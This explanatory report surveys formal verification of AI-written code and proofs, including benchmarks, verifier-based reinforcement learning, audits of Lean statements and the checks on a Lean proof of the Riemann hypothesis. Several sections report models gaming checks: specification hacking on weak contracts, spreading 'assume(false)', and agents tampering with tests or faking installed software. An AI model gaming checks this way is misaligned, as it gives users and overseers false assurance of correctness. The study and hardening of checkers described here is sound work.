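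People were more closely involved in writing the specifications for *VeriContest*, a set of 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 of the specifications by hand. A coding agent drafted the rest, and experts reviewed them. On a single attempt, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the plain-language description for 97.5% of the problems, but a correct specification for only 57.2%. Given both the specification and the code, it found a proof for 13.8%. It completed all three steps from the description alone for 6.8%.

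Within five months, the proofs were no longer the bottleneck. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the programs and specifications into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems in about 35 hours for $1,792. The researchers work for Asymptotic, which sells verification. They also ran Opus 5.5 with Verus on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and it proved 49. This result is only loosely comparable with GPT-5.5's, because Opus 5.5 is newer and had up to ten attempts with the verifier's feedback, proving only 18 of the 50 on the first. The Verus proofs had also been public since May, so the model may have seen them in training, but nobody had published proofs in Lean.

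Before agents could attempt the benchmark, its specifications had to be restated for the new tool. A conversion program restated 768 of them and AI agents the other 239. Serbanuta and colleagues confirmed 658 of the restated versions with test cases. For 178 of the others, the review covered only a sample of 40 and found no errors. A specification that lost a clause in translation would have been easier to prove, and Lean would have given no warning.

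Ke and colleagues tested their system on benchmarks that supply the property to prove. It solved 95.2% of 475 tasks from earlier studies and 91.5% of 1,000 C programs from a verification contest. When models write their own specifications, a high pass rate means less, because a specification may leave out some of the problem's requirements. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) measured both how many programs the verifier accepted and how many of a problem's requirements the model's specification covered. With one of the methods tested, the verifier accepted 86 of 100 programs by Kimi-K2.7-Code in each of three languages, but the average share of requirements covered was 59% in one language, 83% in another and 93% in the third.

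### What models learn when the verdict is the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that score well. A verifier can supply the score without human graders. Tan's master's thesis at MIT tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 618 Dafny tasks from the vericoding benchmark. The model wrote eight programs per task. A program scored 1 if it passed the verifier, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Programs that altered the contract or used certain constructs to bypass verification also scored 0. On 265 tasks kept out of training, the average score rose from 0.02 to a peak of 0.58.

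Tan then looked at the model's programs for five of those tasks. Many of the accepted ones were only a line or so long. One task was a packing problem whose contract required only that the answer not be negative, and the model returned 0. Another asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its contract included a helper function that calculated this area, and the model returned the helper's result.

Tan calls both cases specification hacking, but they have different consequences. The farm program gives the right answer, so a user would have no reason to complain. The problem is that the model earned full reward without having to work out the formula. The packing program is wrong, and anyone who relied on the passed check would have been misled. Because only five tasks were examined, nobody knows how much of the 0.58 came from either kind.

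The training method itself favours tasks with such shortcuts. It compares the eight attempts at a task with one another, so with a pass-or-fail score, it learns nothing from a task on which all eight pass or all eight fail. If each attempt passes with probability *p*, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸.

A hard task that the model solves honestly 1% of the time gives a mix of passes and failures in about 8% of cases. If a weak contract lets the model pass 30% of the time, this rises to 94%. Much of what the model learns early on can therefore come from tasks with weak contracts.

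To fix this, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark for difficulty, for how faithfully the contract matched the description, and for how much of the answer the contract gave away. About half of them, 1,149, passed. The filter removed 71% of the tasks from the source of Tan's original training set, whose contracts language models had written from programming exercises, and 34% of those from DafnyBench, a collection of programs and contracts written by people. It rejected some tasks only because they were too easy, so these percentages overstate the share of bad contracts.

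Training worked much less well on the filtered tasks. The score on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.25 and then fell to 0.10. In a further experiment, Tan used a 30-billion-parameter model, let it revise each program up to three times using the verifier's error messages, and gave a score of −0.5 for tampering with the contract or bypassing the verifier. The share of held-out tasks it solved within four attempts rose from 5% to 31%. Tan changed the model, the scoring and the number of attempts together, so the experiment does not show which change helped. However, revising programs contributed little, since the model eventually succeeded in only 14 of the 558 logged training runs in which its first attempt failed.

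### Programs that skip the proof

Models also produce candidates that bypass the proof when nobody has trained them on verdicts. In *AutoVerus*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to add invariants and other proof steps to 150 small Rust programs, and the system proved 137 of them. Along the way, the model produced 2,637 candidate proofs, and the researchers' filter rejected 326 (12.4%) as unsafe. An unsafe candidate changes the program or its contract, or tells the verifier to assume something it should prove. Some of these changes don't look like attempts to cheat. GPT-4, for example, tended to simplify one loop that it should only have annotated. A proof about the simplified loop doesn't verify the original, so the filter strips out the proof steps and checks that the remaining code is the same as before.

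When a model learns from outputs that a verifier has accepted, a rare shortcut can become common. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) used Llama 3.1 70B to translate Dafny programs into Verus. Translations that Verus accepted were added to the model's later prompts as examples, but the model was not retrained. In a test on 100 programs with the filters switched off, the model at first produced a single translation that used `assume(false)`. This statement tells the verifier to treat a contradiction as true, and because anything follows from a contradiction, any program then passes. After that translation became an example, the model soon used the statement in all its programs.

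After the researchers blocked that statement, the model found other ways to pass, such as trivial contracts and a rarely used setting that permits infinite loops. Their full system has three filters. The first searches for a fixed list of forbidden features, and the second uses a language model to compare each translation with the original program. The third is an "exploit model", which tries to satisfy the translated contract with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty list. If it succeeds, the contract is too weak, and the system discards the translation. This filter would catch the sorting contract that permits an empty list, but it might miss a contract that only a slightly less trivial program can exploit.

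Larger projects need some escape hatches, for instance to state facts about hardware, so the checks in *TLA-Verus* (2026) reject only those that the agent added to the original task. The checks also cover the contents of macros, shorthand that the compiler expands into longer code, because a macro could hide an assumption.

These filters work well because the forbidden features are few and appear in the program's text. A weak contract contains nothing forbidden, so the filters miss it. Tan's scoring already gave no reward for altered contracts or common escape hatches, but the model still earned full reward for returning 0.

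### The case for verifier rewards

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, obtained much better results from a more careful reward. They give partial credit for the share of proof obligations that a program meets. For example, if a task consists of four postconditions and the solver proves three, the program scores 0.75. The system fixes the list of obligations before the model starts, so the model cannot raise its score by setting itself easier ones. A separate audit checks for tampering, and its verdict overrides the verifier's:

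| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, contract unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Incomplete proof, contract unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Complete proof of an altered contract | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A program that assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

With these scores, an honest failure always scores higher than a detected shortcut. After training, the model wrote verified code for 93.5% of held-out DafnyBench tasks, up from 66.1%. The same training with a pass-or-fail reward reached 71.0%, and training the model to imitate reference proofs reached 53.2%. On SWE-Proof, whose contracts describe fixes to real Python projects, the share of tasks with verified code rose from 56.3% to 100%.

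These figures count programs that satisfy the contracts as given, so they would look the same if some contracts were weak and the model had learned to exploit them. The audit cannot rule this out because it compares each contract only with the original version. Tan's ratings are a reason to take the possibility seriously, at least for DafnyBench.

In a further experiment, the agent also had to write the actual fix for each project. Ma and colleagues checked the fixes with the project's own tests, which were independent of the verifier and hidden from the agent. The share of fixes that passed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. This is good evidence that the training taught the model more than how to satisfy contracts. It also shows the limits of the proofs, which concern a small Python model of each fix rather than the fix itself.

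Verifiers can also select training data. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) used language models to write programs with contracts and proofs, and kept 6.9 million that Verus accepted. After training on these and on records of a stronger agent at work, an open model with 32 billion parameters proved 83% of the AutoVerus tasks, compared with 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 2% of the cost. On harder tasks from real systems, it proved 49%, compared with 54% for Sonnet. People had curated both sets of test tasks, so weak contracts in the training data could waste effort but could not directly inflate these results.

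The permission-policy experiments of Arunkumar and colleagues isolate the effect of a lenient checker, one that errs towards accepting. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on verdicts from deliberately degraded checkers while an exact checker scored every output in the background. In every repetition, the model trained with one lenient checker had a lower true score than a model trained on exact verdicts, and most of the differences were statistically significant. A second lenient checker did more damage. The training procedure did not cause this harm by itself, because it worked better with exact verdicts. However, the researchers had exact verdicts only because they chose an artificial problem in which a program can compute every right answer.

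### Tests, scripts and model judges as rewards

Most tasks used to train and evaluate agents have weaker checkers than Dafny or Verus. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks without seeing the checkers' code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%), according to a language model whose judgements people audited. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, 47 of the 89 tasks were exploitable. Some exploits interfere with the tests or the checking program, and others leave fake versions of the software the agent was supposed to install.

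An agent can also get full marks for unfinished work without cheating. *Veritas* (2026) removed one piece from the reference solution to each of 106 software tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark, and the checker still awarded full marks on 36 of them. The paper also audited MCP-Atlas, in which a language model judges the answers. On 72 of its 500 tasks, the judge gave different verdicts on identical input.

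Model judges can be easy to fool. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects measurements from other studies. In one, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to the MATH-500 problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. In another, judges were given single symbols or stock opening phrases in place of answers. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%.

Developers can look for such faults before they start training. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) did this by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs to expose its faults. Ray wrote checkers with common mistakes, such as a mathematics checker that accepted the first number anywhere in an answer and a code checker that accepted programs that printed the expected text instead of returning it. The faulty checkers accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 56% of wrong programs and 87%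 of wrong tool calls, which are requests from a model to outside software.

Ray designed the wrong answers to trigger these faults, so the rates don't show how common the faults are in practice. The repairs are more informative. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the mathematics rate from 83% to 23%. For code, comparing returned values cut the rate from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero on these cases. Ray also simulated training with a simple search over answer templates. With the faulty mathematics checker, the average reward reached 0.97, but the stricter checker accepted only 15% of the answers.

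Zeng and colleagues automated the repairs. Their system first moves the checker to a separate computing environment, where the agent cannot edit it. One model then searches for exploits and another repairs the checker, over several rounds. Before accepting a repair, the system confirms that honest solutions still pass. The models that did this were weaker than those used for the final test. On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, Claude Opus 5 had the following success rates per attempt:

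| What Opus 5 tried to do | Original checker | Checker isolated | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat without seeing the checker's code | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheat after reading the checker's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Solve the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The repairs greatly reduced cheating with little harm to honest work, but an agent that could read the checker's code still cheated successfully more than half the time. These checkers are therefore safer when their code is secret, but a model in training can learn about a secret checker from its verdicts. A sound program verifier does not depend on secrecy, although an agent can still look for a program that satisfies the contract and does nothing useful.

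### Testing the contract

Huang and colleagues train models to write contracts for existing programs. The verifier's verdict is a particularly poor reward for this task because it only confirms that the program satisfies the contract, and every program satisfies the vacuous contract `ensures true`. Their system, SpecRL, therefore also measures how much a contract rules out. It runs the program on sample inputs, changes the outputs to values the program would never produce, and counts how many of these changed outputs the contract rejects.

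The function that finds the largest number returns −1 for an empty list. The contract given earlier excludes empty lists and requires only that the result be at least as large as every number. A stronger one allows any list and adds that, unless the list is empty, the result must be one of its numbers:

| Input | True result | False result | Earlier contract | Stronger contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
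| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| empty list | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

The earlier contract scores 1/4 and the stronger one 3/4, although the program satisfies both. To score 4/4, the model would have to add that the result for an empty list is −1. A trivial contract earns no reward because it rejects nothing. On programs unlike those in training, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote contracts that passed the verifier 50% more often, in relative terms, than those of a model trained only on examples. Its score for rejecting false results was 26% higher, also in relative terms.

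The measure compares the contract with the program, but doesn't compare either one with what the program was meant to do. If the function had a bug that made it skip the last number, the highest-scoring contract would describe the bug. SpecRL's test results can therefore show that a contract is vague, but not that the program is wrong.

Xie and colleagues could use the same kind of test to compare contracts with intent, because programming-contest websites had independently accepted their reference programs. They tested whether their contracts accepted false results and found 60 incomplete postconditions, even though experts had reviewed the specifications. The contract for finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list accepted −9 and −8 as positions. The test could run only 85% of the postconditions, so people had to check the rest by reading them.

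## Audits of formal statements in mathematics

A program's contract can leave out much of what its users want, but in mathematics the theorem is the whole specification. Someone who asks for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has no further unstated requirements. Experts can also check the formal statement of a famous theorem once and reuse it for every later attempt at a proof. The strong claim, that a passed check makes the proposer irrelevant, is therefore most likely to hold in mathematics, and it has held up well for a few famous theorems. But hundreds of less famous formal statements have turned out not to mean what their writers intended.

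### How Lean accepts a proof

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as a value of that type. Types in ordinary programs separate numbers from text, or payers from payees, but Lean's types can express nearly any statement in mathematics. For example, a proof of "*P* and *Q*" is a pair of proofs, one of *P* and one of *Q*. A proof of "if *P* and *Q* are true, then *Q* and *P* are true" is a function that takes any such pair and returns it in reverse order. A proof written as an expression like this is called a proof term.

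People rarely write long proof terms by hand. They write tactics, commands such as "simplify this equation" or "argue by induction", which Lean runs to build the term. A language model can write the tactics or the term itself. Either way, the kernel works out the type of the finished term and checks that it matches the stated theorem. If a faulty tactic builds a bad term, the kernel rejects it, so nobody has to trust the tactics either.

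A reader still has to inspect the statement, the definitions it uses and the axioms behind the proof. The definitions matter because a theorem about the zeta function is about whatever function the library defines under that name. Lean can list the axioms any theorem depends on. Three are standard: two statements are equal if each implies the other, one can choose an element from any non-empty type, and related objects become equal when one groups them into classes. Any other axiom in the list means the proof may assume something it should prove. Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof, `sorry`, appears in the list as an extra axiom.

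Even a careful reader can misjudge a statement that looks right. A function in Lean must return a value for every input, so the library assigns values where ordinary mathematics has none. For natural numbers, which in Lean start at 0, 2 − 3 = 0. Division by zero also gives zero. These conventions do not make the logic inconsistent, but they can change what a statement means. The identity (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a*, which always holds on paper, fails for Lean's natural numbers when *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, because (2 − 3) + 3 = 3. The claim that some number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0 is false on paper but provable in Lean by taking *x* = 0.

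Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a two-line example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It states that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is not equal to *cⁿ*. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The intended theorem is about positive numbers. This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement, but a mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous.

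### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof that Alpöge released in November 2026 is the strongest case for relying on a checker. Nobody has read its 17 million lines in full. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written-out versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The statement takes up only two lines. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, which assigns a complex number to almost every complex number *s* and is closely connected with the distribution of primes. In Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, the statement is that for every *s* with ζ(*s*) = 0, if *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and is not 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

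Mathlib contains a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which remains unproved. The note accompanying the change that added it, *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*, describes the statement as an extra "just for fun". *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) recounts that Loeffler's first version omitted the condition that *s* is not 1, and that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. On paper, ζ has no value at 1, but in Lean it must have one. Mathlib's construction subtracts 1/(1 − *s*), which at *s* = 1 is 1/0 and therefore 0 in Lean, so ζ(1) comes out at about −0.977. Without the condition, if this arbitrary value had happened to be 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal statement would have been trivially false.

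The statement therefore came from a trusted party, as Appel and colleagues require for code from strangers. Neither Alpöge nor Claude could choose a more convenient statement.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published the results of his checks on the day of the release. The main ones in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, were:

| What the check covered | Program | Result |
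|---|---|---|
| Whether all 175,187 files compile | Lean | No errors |
| Which axioms the theorems use | Lean's axiom list | Only the three standard ones |
| Whether the copy of Mathlib is the official one | Comparison of 8,322 compiled files | Identical |
| Whether the theorems match the intended statements | con-leche, in comparison mode | All five match |
| Every file, a second time | leanchecker, which uses Lean's kernel | Accepted |
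| The exported proof | nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| The exported proof | con-leche | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| Every compiled file | lean4lean, another separate kernel | Accepted, five after a higher limit on steps |

The exported proof is a 62-gigabyte file that contains the proof terms without the programs that built them. The volunteers checked this file, so no malicious code in the source could interfere with the checkers. Older versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron could neither accept nor reject the proof, because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Lean's kernel and comparator, the usual tool for matching statements, were still running on the export when Sutherland last updated the page. By the next day, the Lean community blog had reported that the kernel accepted the proof and that comparator confirmed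 the match.

Con-leche deserves more weight than another ordinary checker because it comes with a proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem. Joachim Breitner built it after people had found a series of bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers, as he describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026).

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate set of checks at the University of Waterloo. All the files compiled, the proof used only the three standard axioms, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, an agent from the company whose model had helped write the proof. The agent could have misreported a failure, but a false report would have been easy to expose because both mathematicians published their logs and dozens of other people compiled the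 library and obtained the same exported file.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, rewritten with Claude. Rubinstein ran comparator on it for five hours, and all six kernels accepted the proof. The theorems' text is unchanged, but the new version builds on a different release of Mathlib, and the same text in Lean can state a different theorem if the definitions underneath differ. Sutherland compared those definitions and found that the top-level ones agree while some lower ones differ. There is no sign of a problem, but nobody had formally proved the two sets of definitions equivalent.

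None of these checks explains why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with help from three companies' AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further claims but doesn't prove any of them outright. For now, mathematicians accept the result because of the checkers and the two-line statement.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

Two other large AI-written proofs from 2026 concern theorems that people had already proved on paper. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize a proof of the theorem himself, tried to compile the code and ran out of memory. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores, where the proof compiled and comparator confirmed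 the statement.

The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, but earlier work in Lean had covered the smaller ones. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard writes that he was already 99.9% sure of the theorem and that, as far as he understands the argument, the Lean version follows the early literature and adds nothing. The work exposed no serious error in the published proof.

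The published proof of the classification of finite simple groups was in worse condition. The theorem lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents to translate it into Lean, and after 24 days they had 43.1 million lines. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the errors they found in the literature were small, such as misprints, wrong table entries and forgotten hypotheses, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy.

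The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, a key claim in John Walter's 1986 proof fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon on a different route, which required a new theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) reports that the original proof was wrong but the theorem is true. For forty years, mathematicians had relied on an argument with a false step that the kernel would reject no matter who wrote it.

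The formal statement of this theorem is harder to trust than that of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib does not yet define most of the sporadic groups, so the statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully. He considers the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

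A proof of the theorem is good evidence that Tau Ceti's list of finite simple groups leaves nothing out, but weaker evidence that it contains only what it should. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group by mistake, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could pass. But if a definition were too broad, the theorem would still be true and might even be easier to prove. In the extreme case, a family whose definition admitted every finite simple group would make the theorem trivial.

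Some formal proofs prove a different theorem from the one readers have in mind. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems in the release that come with Lean code, and for about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from section 5. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but someone who heard only that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily think it did.

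### Faulty statements in benchmarks

Researchers use benchmarks, which are collections of formal statements, to measure how well AI systems prove theorems. Few of these statements have been scrutinized nearly as closely as the Riemann hypothesis. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited 13 versions of five widely used benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total. They wrote programs that search for common hazards in Lean statements and report one only if Lean cannot automatically rule it out. For example, the programs do not report a division by *x* if the statement assumes that *x* is positive.

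The programs produced 4,833 findings, mostly of these kinds:

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Division by something that might be zero | 1,518 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers that might stop at zero | 796 |
| A function such as a square root or logarithm with an input that might lie outside its usual range | 540 |
| Division of whole numbers that might drop a remainder | 538 |
| An axiom or an unfinished proof in place of a proof | 199 |
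| Concrete values that disprove the statement | 79 |

Of the findings, 398 have a machine-checkable certificate, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other. More than half of these (208) come from one benchmark, ProverBench, as do all 199 findings about axioms. The axiom fault is serious because a solver can "prove" such a problem by citing the axiom, but the 199 findings are instances of one repeated mistake rather than separate misunderstandings of mathematics.

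Dividing the 4,833 findings by the 10,318 statements would not give an error rate, because many findings are only warnings and one statement can trigger several. When a language model reviewed the warnings for ProverBench, it dismissed about a third, none of them confirmed faults. Seven of the 13 versions are copies or revisions of the same benchmark, miniF2F, so a fault in the original may be counted several times. But the programs also cannot detect when a translator has left out half of the problem, so the true rate could be lower or higher than this ratio.

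A problem in CombiBench concerned the smallest period of a sequence, the shortest distance after which it repeats. The Lean version assumed that no natural number smaller than *N* was a period. But 0 is smaller than *N*, and every sequence repeats after a shift of 0. No sequence satisfies the assumption, so the theorem was vacuous and anyone could prove it in a line or two.

The other example, from ProverBench, was wrong before anyone translated it into Lean. The problem gives *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*, as the general solution of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy*. The left side should be *u* + *x*√3. For example, *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 solve the equation and give *u* = 1. The printed formula then requires √3 to be a power of 2 + √3, which it isn't, while the corrected formula gives 1 = (2 + √3)⁰. The Lean version also did not define *u*.

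Faults like these can raise or lower a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected by hand 20 problems that had certified faults. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, which were impossible. After the corrections, one solved three and the other two. In ProofNet, by contrast, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, some statements were weaker than the textbook exercises, and pass rates fell when the researchers tested provers on a version that people had repaired. The two effects can partly cancel within a benchmark, so a plausible total score does not show that the statements are sound.

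### Conjectures that nobody has proved

For a theorem with a known proof, a faulty statement often comes to light when someone tries to formalize the proof. An open conjecture offers no such help. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of them open problems, by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. Its contributors have repaired 291 mis-stated problems so far, which they sort by where the fault arose:

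- **Translation.** The informal problem is accurate and explicit, but the Lean version differs from it.
- **Underspecified.** The informal problem is accurate but leaves out details that a human reader would supply.
- **Source.** The informal text itself is not what its author intended.

The two largest groups, with 48% and 35% of the repairs, are both types of translation error. Errors at the other levels may not be rare, because a Lean expert can find a translation error by comparing two texts but needs to know the subject to notice that the source is wrong.

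Problem 978 in an online catalogue of questions by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős shows what a repair can involve. It asks whether, for a polynomial *f* of degree *k*, there are infinitely many *n* for which no prime raised to the power *k* − 2 divides *f*(*n*). Attempts to write this in Lean showed that it needed several conditions. One is that *k* is greater than 3. If *k* were 3, the question would be whether infinitely many values have no prime factor, and the answer is plainly no. Another is that no prime raised to the power *k* − 2 divides every value of *f*. The catalogue's maintainers have since changed the informal problem as well.

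Some problems ask for a number or a set instead of a proof. Their Lean statements contain a blank that the solver must fill in before proving that the answer is correct. The kernel can accept a useless answer, because a solver asked for the smallest *n* with property *P* could define the answer in exactly those words, much as Tan's model returned the contract's own helper function. A person has to judge whether the answer is informative.

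New results have already been proved against statements in the collection, which the provers did not write. After mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question about polynomials, a formal proof confirmed it using the statement already in the collection. OpenAI's proof that certain fluid equations with an external force can break down also uses the collection's statement, with only technical adjustments.

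Erdős Problem 124 asks about writing whole numbers as sums of distinct powers of several bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. In late 2025 Boris Alexeev gave the Lean statement to Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system, which found a proof that the kernel accepted. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until the AI found a trivial proof. The proven version allows the number 1, the zeroth power of every base, as a term in the sums, while a harder version excludes it.

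*Formal Conjectures* gives a more favourable account, saying that the statement had an unintended extra hypothesis but Aristotle's proof did not need it. Both accounts can be right, because a proof can avoid using the extra hypothesis and still solve an easier problem than the one people cared about.

Problem 728 had a similar weakness, but mathematicians corrected it before the final proof. The problem asks for infinitely many whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that *a*!·*b*! divides *n*!·(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *a*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *a*. Both *a* and *b* must be at least a fixed fraction of *n*, and *a* + *b* must exceed *n* by more than a multiple of log *n*. If *a* equals *n*, both products are *n*!·*b*!, so the division always works and the problem is trivial. Mathematicians discussing it online concluded that Erdős must have meant *a* and *b* to stay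 clearly below *n*. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle proved the version with that restriction, though the kernel would have accepted a proof of either version.

### How to test a formal statement

The simplest test is to prove easy facts that should follow if the definitions are right. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 such test statements and 608 that develop the basic theory of new definitions, which together make up 36% of the collection. For a conjecture about all cases, contributors can also state the cases that mathematicians have already settled. One conjecture is that Hadamard matrices, square grids of 1 and −1 with a special property, exist in every size 4*k*. Mathematicians know this is true for every *k* up to 166. If someone disproved the Lean statement for *k* = 10, the definition would have to be wrong.

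Proving that at least one object satisfies all of a theorem's hypotheses is a useful check. It would have immediately exposed the flaw in the CombiBench problem about periods, because no sequence satisfied its hypotheses.

A second approach is to try to prove that the statement is false. A program can disprove Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem by trying small numbers. For harder statements, the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, on the collection to attempt both a proof and a disproof. When they inspect the successes, they mostly find faulty statements, not new mathematics. A disproof reveals a statement that is too strong, and a surprisingly short proof may reveal one that is too weak, as with Problem 124. If neither attempt succeeds, the maintainers learn little about whether the statement is faulty, because a correct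 statement of an open problem would give the same result. As provers improve, failed attempts become stronger evidence that a statement is correct.

A second person can also restate the problem independently and try to prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. The proof will fail if only one writer forgot that Lean's natural numbers include 0, but it will succeed if both forgot. The test therefore works best when the writers start from different definitions or textbooks.

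Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, an unsigned web page, applies a related test to the Riemann hypothesis by removing one condition at a time and proving in Lean what changes. Without the exception for −2, −4, −6 and so on, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0. Without the condition that *s* is not 1, the statement is equivalent to the original, because the arbitrary value assigned to ζ(1) isn't 0. Alpöge's release also restates the hypothesis, and Lean confirms that the two wordings are the same proposition.

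The test is more valuable for the release's other three theorems, whose statements the release supplied itself. They extend the hypothesis to Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are relatives of ζ. Two of them cover only zeros whose real part is greater than 0. If the condition were "at least 0" instead, both would be false, because some of these functions have genuine zeros with real part exactly 0. This shows readers why the inequality is strict, a detail they might otherwise overlook.

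Some faults are easier to prevent than to find. If a translator mistypes a variable's name, Lean can treat the misspelling as a new variable and add it to the theorem without a warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching this feature off so that a statement with such a misspelling fails to compile. They also recommend recording the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib, since later versions may define the same terms differently.

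Language models can compare a formal statement with its informal source, which no fixed program can do. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two models on 92 problems whose faults people had already identified, asking about six types of error in each. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. Both models were better at detecting a missing condition or a wrong definition than a change in meaning introduced by translation. Newer models may do better than these two. With these error rates, a model can help experts decide which statements to read first, but someone who accepted every statement it did not flag would miss about one error in eleven.

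## Searches for faults in the checkers themselves

A correct formal statement is of little use if the checker accepts a false proof of it. In a proof assistant, the kernel should prevent this, and trust in the kernel's few thousand lines of code is largely what justifies ignoring who wrote a proof. In 2026 people used AI models to search kernels for mistakes and found many. A researcher using Claude found seven soundness bugs in Rocq. Lean's developers fixed at least eight soundness bugs between 22 July and 14 September. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Isabelle has had such bugs too.

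One such bug can be enough to defeat a kernel completely, because a proposer who gets a contradiction accepted can then prove anything.

### Lean's bugs of July 2026

Patrick Hulin found the first of the summer's Lean bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the fix came out on 22 July, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). A kernel should reject any definition that refers to an undeclared variable. Lean's kernel checked for this in ordinary definitions and theorems, but not in "opaque" definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs.

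An attacker needs a metaprogram, code that runs while Lean is building a proof, to exploit this gap. Tactics are metaprograms, and a proof's author can write new ones. Lean's developers note that a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so this bug added little risk.

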